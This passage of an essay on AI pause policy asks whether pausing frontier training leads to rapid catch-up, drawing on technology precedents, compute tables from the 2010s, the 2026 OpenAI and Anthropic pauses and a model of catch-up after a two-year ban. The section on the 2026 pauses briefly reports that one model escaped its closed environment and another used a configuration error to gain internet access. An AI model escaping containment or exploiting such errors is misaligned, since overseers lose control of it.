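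Some people oppose a pause for other reasons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the technology has great benefits. He still wants companies to slow down.

The main factual disagreement is over whether a laboratory that stopped enlarging its training runs would later resume at its old rate of progress or catch up to where it would have been, a question AI Impacts includes in its list of cruxes. If it only resumed at the old rate, a two-year pause would delay everything by two years.

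### Precedents in other technologies

AI Impacts looked for catch-up growth in several hundred graphs of technological progress, mostly from a database of 135 technologies and a set of 21 case studies. It wanted cases where something external, such as a war or a ban, had interrupted progress while an important input kept improving.

The closest match to an overhang was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and significant progress resumed only in 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and once somebody put one in a car, the record rose very quickly for two years. It did not quite reach the pre-war trend before progress stopped again. Very few people were trying to break the record, so the case is weak evidence about an industry with large budgets.

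Progress in optical cables looks more like the feared pattern, with a clear trend, a flat stretch and a fast return to the trend. But the stall had a technical cause, because the next generation of cables required three design changes at once. The neural networks of the 1990s and 2000s resemble the cables more than the racing cars, because their stall was also technical and ended when several missing pieces came together.

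AI Impacts concluded that catch-up growth after a pause is at least uncommon. One reader of the article replied that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. This is a fair objection to comparing AI with other technologies, so it matters how much computing power the successes of the 2010s used.

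### How much computing power was idle in 2012

Idle chips can explain a later system only if that system could have run on them. The research institute Epoch AI estimates how many arithmetic operations it took to train each of several hundred models. The table gives Epoch's figures in units of 10¹⁸ (a billion billion) operations.

| System | Published | Training operations (10¹⁸) | Multiple of AlexNet |
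|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Google's DistBelief speech network | December 2012 | 0.31 | 0.7 |
| DQN, the Atari player | December 2013 | 0.0028 | 0.006 |
| First translator with attention | September 2014 | 1.6 | 3 |
| Sutskever's translator | September 2014 | 56 | 120 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 1.5 | 3 |
| AlphaGo, Fan Hui version | October 2015 | 380 | 810 |
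| AlphaGo, Lee Sedol version | January 2016 | 1,900 | 4,000 |
| GNMT, Google's translator | September 2016 | 6,600 | 14,000 |

Most of the systems that first matched an older method needed about as much computing as AlexNet or less. The attention translator needed three times as much as AlexNet, and the Edinburgh group's Go network of 2014 needed only one gaming card. A university could have run any of these on the chips of 2012, so the overhang account fits them well. But translation also needed the attention method, which nobody published for another two years.

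AlphaGo and GNMT needed hundreds or thousands of times as much computing as AlexNet. Epoch AI's estimate for GNMT, 14,000 times AlexNet's computing, may be too high for a single network. Google's basic English–French model took roughly 50 times as many GPU-days as AlexNet. Even if each GPU was ten times as fast as AlexNet's, that is only about 500 times AlexNet's computing, so the estimate probably covers more than that one training run.

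In principle, a rich company could have bought enough computing power for AlphaGo in 2012, four years early. AlexNet took about a week to train on two consumer graphics cards, so a thousand such cards running for 30 days could have done the work of about 2,100 AlexNets if none of their time was wasted. That is more than twice the estimated computation for the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui and about half the estimate for the version that beat Lee Sedol. But the company would have struggled to use so many cards, because engineers in 2012 usually trained a deep network on a single card and had little software for spreading the work over hundreds. Companies also had little reason to spend so much on a method that had only just won its first big contest.

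Training compute grew more through larger budgets than through the use of idle chips. Epoch AI finds that it has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because of increased spending. Over four years, that rate gives a factor of about 375, whereas the growth in computing power per euro that Cireşan and his colleagues estimated in 2010 gives a factor of only 6 to 16.

The trend before and after 2012 is also evidence against a sudden release. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collected training compute figures for 123 notable systems. Before 2010, compute doubled about every 21 months, roughly in line with the improvement in chips. From 2010 to 2022, it doubled about every six months. If researchers had suddenly started using a large stock of idle compute, the amount used in training should have jumped and then returned to its earlier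 growth rate. Sevilla and colleagues found no noticeable jump, only faster growth that lasted for over a decade. Their early trend is based on just 19 systems, though, so they could have missed a modest jump.

Sevilla and colleagues found a break in late 2015, when a few companies began to train systems with 10 to 100 times as much compute as the rest. AlphaGo was the first of these. They presume that large corporate training budgets made the break possible, but they are not confident that these systems form a separate group.

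All these compute estimates are rough, especially those for games. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) put the increase in training compute from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero at 300,000-fold. An older Epoch AI page also gives a high figure for AlphaGo Zero, more than 10²³ operations, but Epoch AI's current table lists 6.5 × 10²⁰, or about 1,400 times as many as AlexNet. The high and low estimates differ by a factor of more than 100, though even the low one is far more compute than anyone used to train a neural network in 2012.

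### How neglect differed from a pause

Nobody halted chip development or neural network research before 2012. A few groups kept working on neural networks, and gamers paid for better graphics cards. The overhang could therefore grow at full speed while most AI researchers ignored it.

A ban on AI progress today would probably slow the growth of the inputs AI depends on. AI is one of the main markets for GPUs and the only market for Google's TPUs, as AI Impacts points out, so chip companies would have less reason to improve them. Investors would move their money elsewhere, and some researchers would change careers. Investors might come back quickly after a ban, but trained people would take longer.

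Bans also rarely end without leaving some restrictions in place. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called for a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Strict guidelines replaced the halt a year later, and the rules are still tighter than they were before it. If an AI ban ended the same way, developers could use only part of what had accumulated during it.

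Other differences point towards a faster restart. In 2012 few people knew how to train a deep network, and almost no company had a team for it. After a pause, AI companies would still have their code, their data centres, many of their staff and hundreds of millions of customers. They would not have to persuade anyone that the method worked, which was much of what happened between 2012 and 2016.

There could still have been an overhang in 2012. Most ImageNet classification teams were using convolutional networks 13 months after AlexNet, which they couldn't have done if they had first needed to wait for new chips or data. The case supports the limited claim that people can put neglected resources to use quickly once somebody shows them how. It doesn't show how large a jump would follow a ban on a method that everybody already uses.

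### Records, products and working habits

The lags for speech, vision, translation and games show how quickly deep learning broke records and entered products, but not how quickly people changed the way they work because of it. When Google switched Chinese-to-English translation to a neural network in 2016, users typed into the same box as before. A translation agency that wanted to reorganise its work around the better output had much more to do, and the launch date does not show how long that took.

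Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, based their 2025 case for slow diffusion on this gap. They argued that AI will spread through the economy only as fast as people and institutions can change, however quickly the methods improve. One of their comparisons is with electricity. Factories saw large gains from electric motors only after owners redesigned buildings and workflows around them, decades after the motors became available. Economists make a similar point about "co-invention", the extra work each firm must do to fit a general technology to its business. The cost of this work differs greatly between firms, so some adopt much later than others.

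Translation offers a test of whether products now switch methods faster than before. Large language models, which companies train mainly on general text rather than paired sentences, have begun to replace the dedicated neural networks that replaced phrase tables. WMT's 2023 findings had the subtitle "LLMs Are Here but Not Quite There Yet", and GPT-4 was among the best systems for several language pairs. The 2024 subtitle was "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in the leading group for most pairs. WMT's organisers ran these general models themselves, so the rankings show when the record fell, not when most entrants switched.

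Google Translate changed more slowly. In June 2024 Google used a language model, PaLM 2, to add 110 languages, most of them with few speakers online. It did not announce Gemini models for ordinary text translation until December 2025. These covered translation between English and nearly 20 major languages, at first in the United States and India. The announcement came 24 months after the 2023 contest results and 13 months after the 2024 results. Google's lag in the previous switch was 24 or 12 months, depending on the starting date. On this evidence, Google Translate replaced its core method no faster in the 2020s than in the 2010s.

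That is limited evidence, for two reasons. Google already had good neural translation by 2023, so it had less to gain from switching than in 2016. Many people also did not need to wait for Google Translate, because they could paste text into a chatbot as soon as a better model came out.

The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from chatbots. Companies now deliver new models through services that customers already use, so a business can often adopt one by changing a single setting. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and two further models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article about the company. Google Translate could hardly have released models seven weeks apart in 2016, when each language pair needed its own model. But this speed applies only to improvements in a product that people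 already have. A law firm that uses AI only to tidy up emails will gain only better emails from a new model until somebody there reorganises the work.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies briefly stopped some of their training in 2026, which might seem to offer a direct test of the overhang argument.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, paused training twice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its closed environment. That pause covered part of its training and lasted two weeks. In September OpenAI paused again after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The second pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training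 of its most advanced models resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic's delay is longer but narrower. On 30 November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text. Amodei's statement, quoted in full in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), gives the delay as at least six weeks. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expects it to make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

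These pauses were too short to show a rebound. If computing power for training grows 4.4-fold a year, it grows by about 5% in 11 days and by 19% in six weeks. Nobody could detect the effect of a 5% difference among the other changes between two models, and a 19% difference would be hard to detect too. Anthropic's delay also had not ended by early December.

The pauses also stopped only one company at a time, while its rivals kept training. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A company that has fallen behind this way has a strong reason to hurry afterwards, whether or not it has unused chips. So even a burst of progress after a pause would not show whether overhang or competition caused it.

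Outsiders would struggle to measure a burst. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The writer still believes the company moved something, because its share prospectus of 26 October already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Such pacing would also make future pauses more useful as evidence.

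So far, there are only models of what such delays do. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If so, over 90% of the delay would disappear, probably mainly because research did not stop rather than because of extremely fast catching up. In the same modelling, limits on research have a much larger effect. A rule that kept every new model out of AI research for its first 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of that research by about two months.

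A limit on research can create its own overhang. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies move most of their chips from improving AI to other uses, such as serving customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. In one of their illustrations, the share of computing power used to improve AI falls from 64% to 19%. A company would still have the chips, so if it dropped the limit, it could more than triple its research computing almost at once. Larsen and Dean want governments to use the extra year to adopt a more lasting policy, which would reduce that risk.

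### An estimate for a two-year pause

The lags from the 2010s cannot be the main basis for estimating how quickly companies would catch up after a pause. They measure how long people took to switch methods, whereas companies restarting after a pause would return to the method they had been using. A better estimate would start with how long those companies would need to make up the missing research.

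Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model by Ryan Greenblatt for software progress, which means getting better results from the same chips:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour is the work of researchers, human or AI. Doubling computing power alone makes progress 37% faster, because researchers can test more ideas but do not come up with more.

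Suppose a worldwide ban stops all research on AI capabilities for two years and is then fully lifted. Without the ban, research compute would have grown 4.4-fold a year (Epoch AI's rate for training compute) and labour would have stayed the same. Progress would have become 4.4^0.45, or about 1.95, times as fast each year. Over the two years, this adds up to about 4.2 years of work at the speed when the ban began.

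After the ban, progress restarts at m times its old speed, and compute again grows 4.4-fold a year. The time needed to do the missing work is

years = ln(1 + 2.79 / m) / 0.667

where 2.79 is how much the speed would have risen during the two lost years, and 0.667 is the natural logarithm of 1.95. The value of m depends on what piled up and who stayed.

| Case | Compute at restart | Labour at restart | m | Months to make up two years |
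|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2 times | Half | 0.93 | 25 |
| Middle | 4.4 times | Unchanged | 1.95 | 16 |
| Fast | 19 times | Unchanged | 3.8 | 10 |

In the slow case, nobody builds extra data centres, half the researchers leave, and chips improve twofold in two years, as Moore's law would suggest. In the fast case, companies keep building data centres at their usual pace throughout the ban, which seems unlikely unless they could use them to serve customers in the meantime.

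The estimates therefore range from no catching up at all (25 months to make two years of progress) to progress at more than twice the normal pace. In no case does progress return to the old trend overnight. Without a ban, the computing power available for training would have grown 19-fold over the two years. Once the ban ended, it would take 18 months to reach that level in the slow case, 12 months in the middle case and 0 months in the fast case. In the slow and middle cases it would still be behind the old trend, which would have kept rising in the meantime. In the fast case, however, the first large training run could use 19 times as much computing power as the last one before the ban, so a noticeable jump might come within months, before researchers had made up the rest of the lost progress.

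These figures could change a lot under different assumptions. Nobody has tested the formula on anything like a 19-fold rise in compute. If AI systems do a growing share of the research, better models would add labour and shorten all three times. A partial ban that stopped only the largest training runs would matter even more, because researchers could keep improving the software on a smaller scale and would have done much of the missing work by the time the ban ended. If regulators kept some restrictions afterwards, as they did for recombinant DNA, the times would be longer.

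Companies could then release the new systems to the public through existing services within days, but they might hold them back for safety tests. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei has written that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Adding up to four months for such a delay gives a total of 10 to 29 months from the end of the ban until the public has the systems it would otherwise have had when the ban ended. This excludes the time firms would need to reorganise their work around those systems, which neither this formula nor the record of the 2010s can establish.
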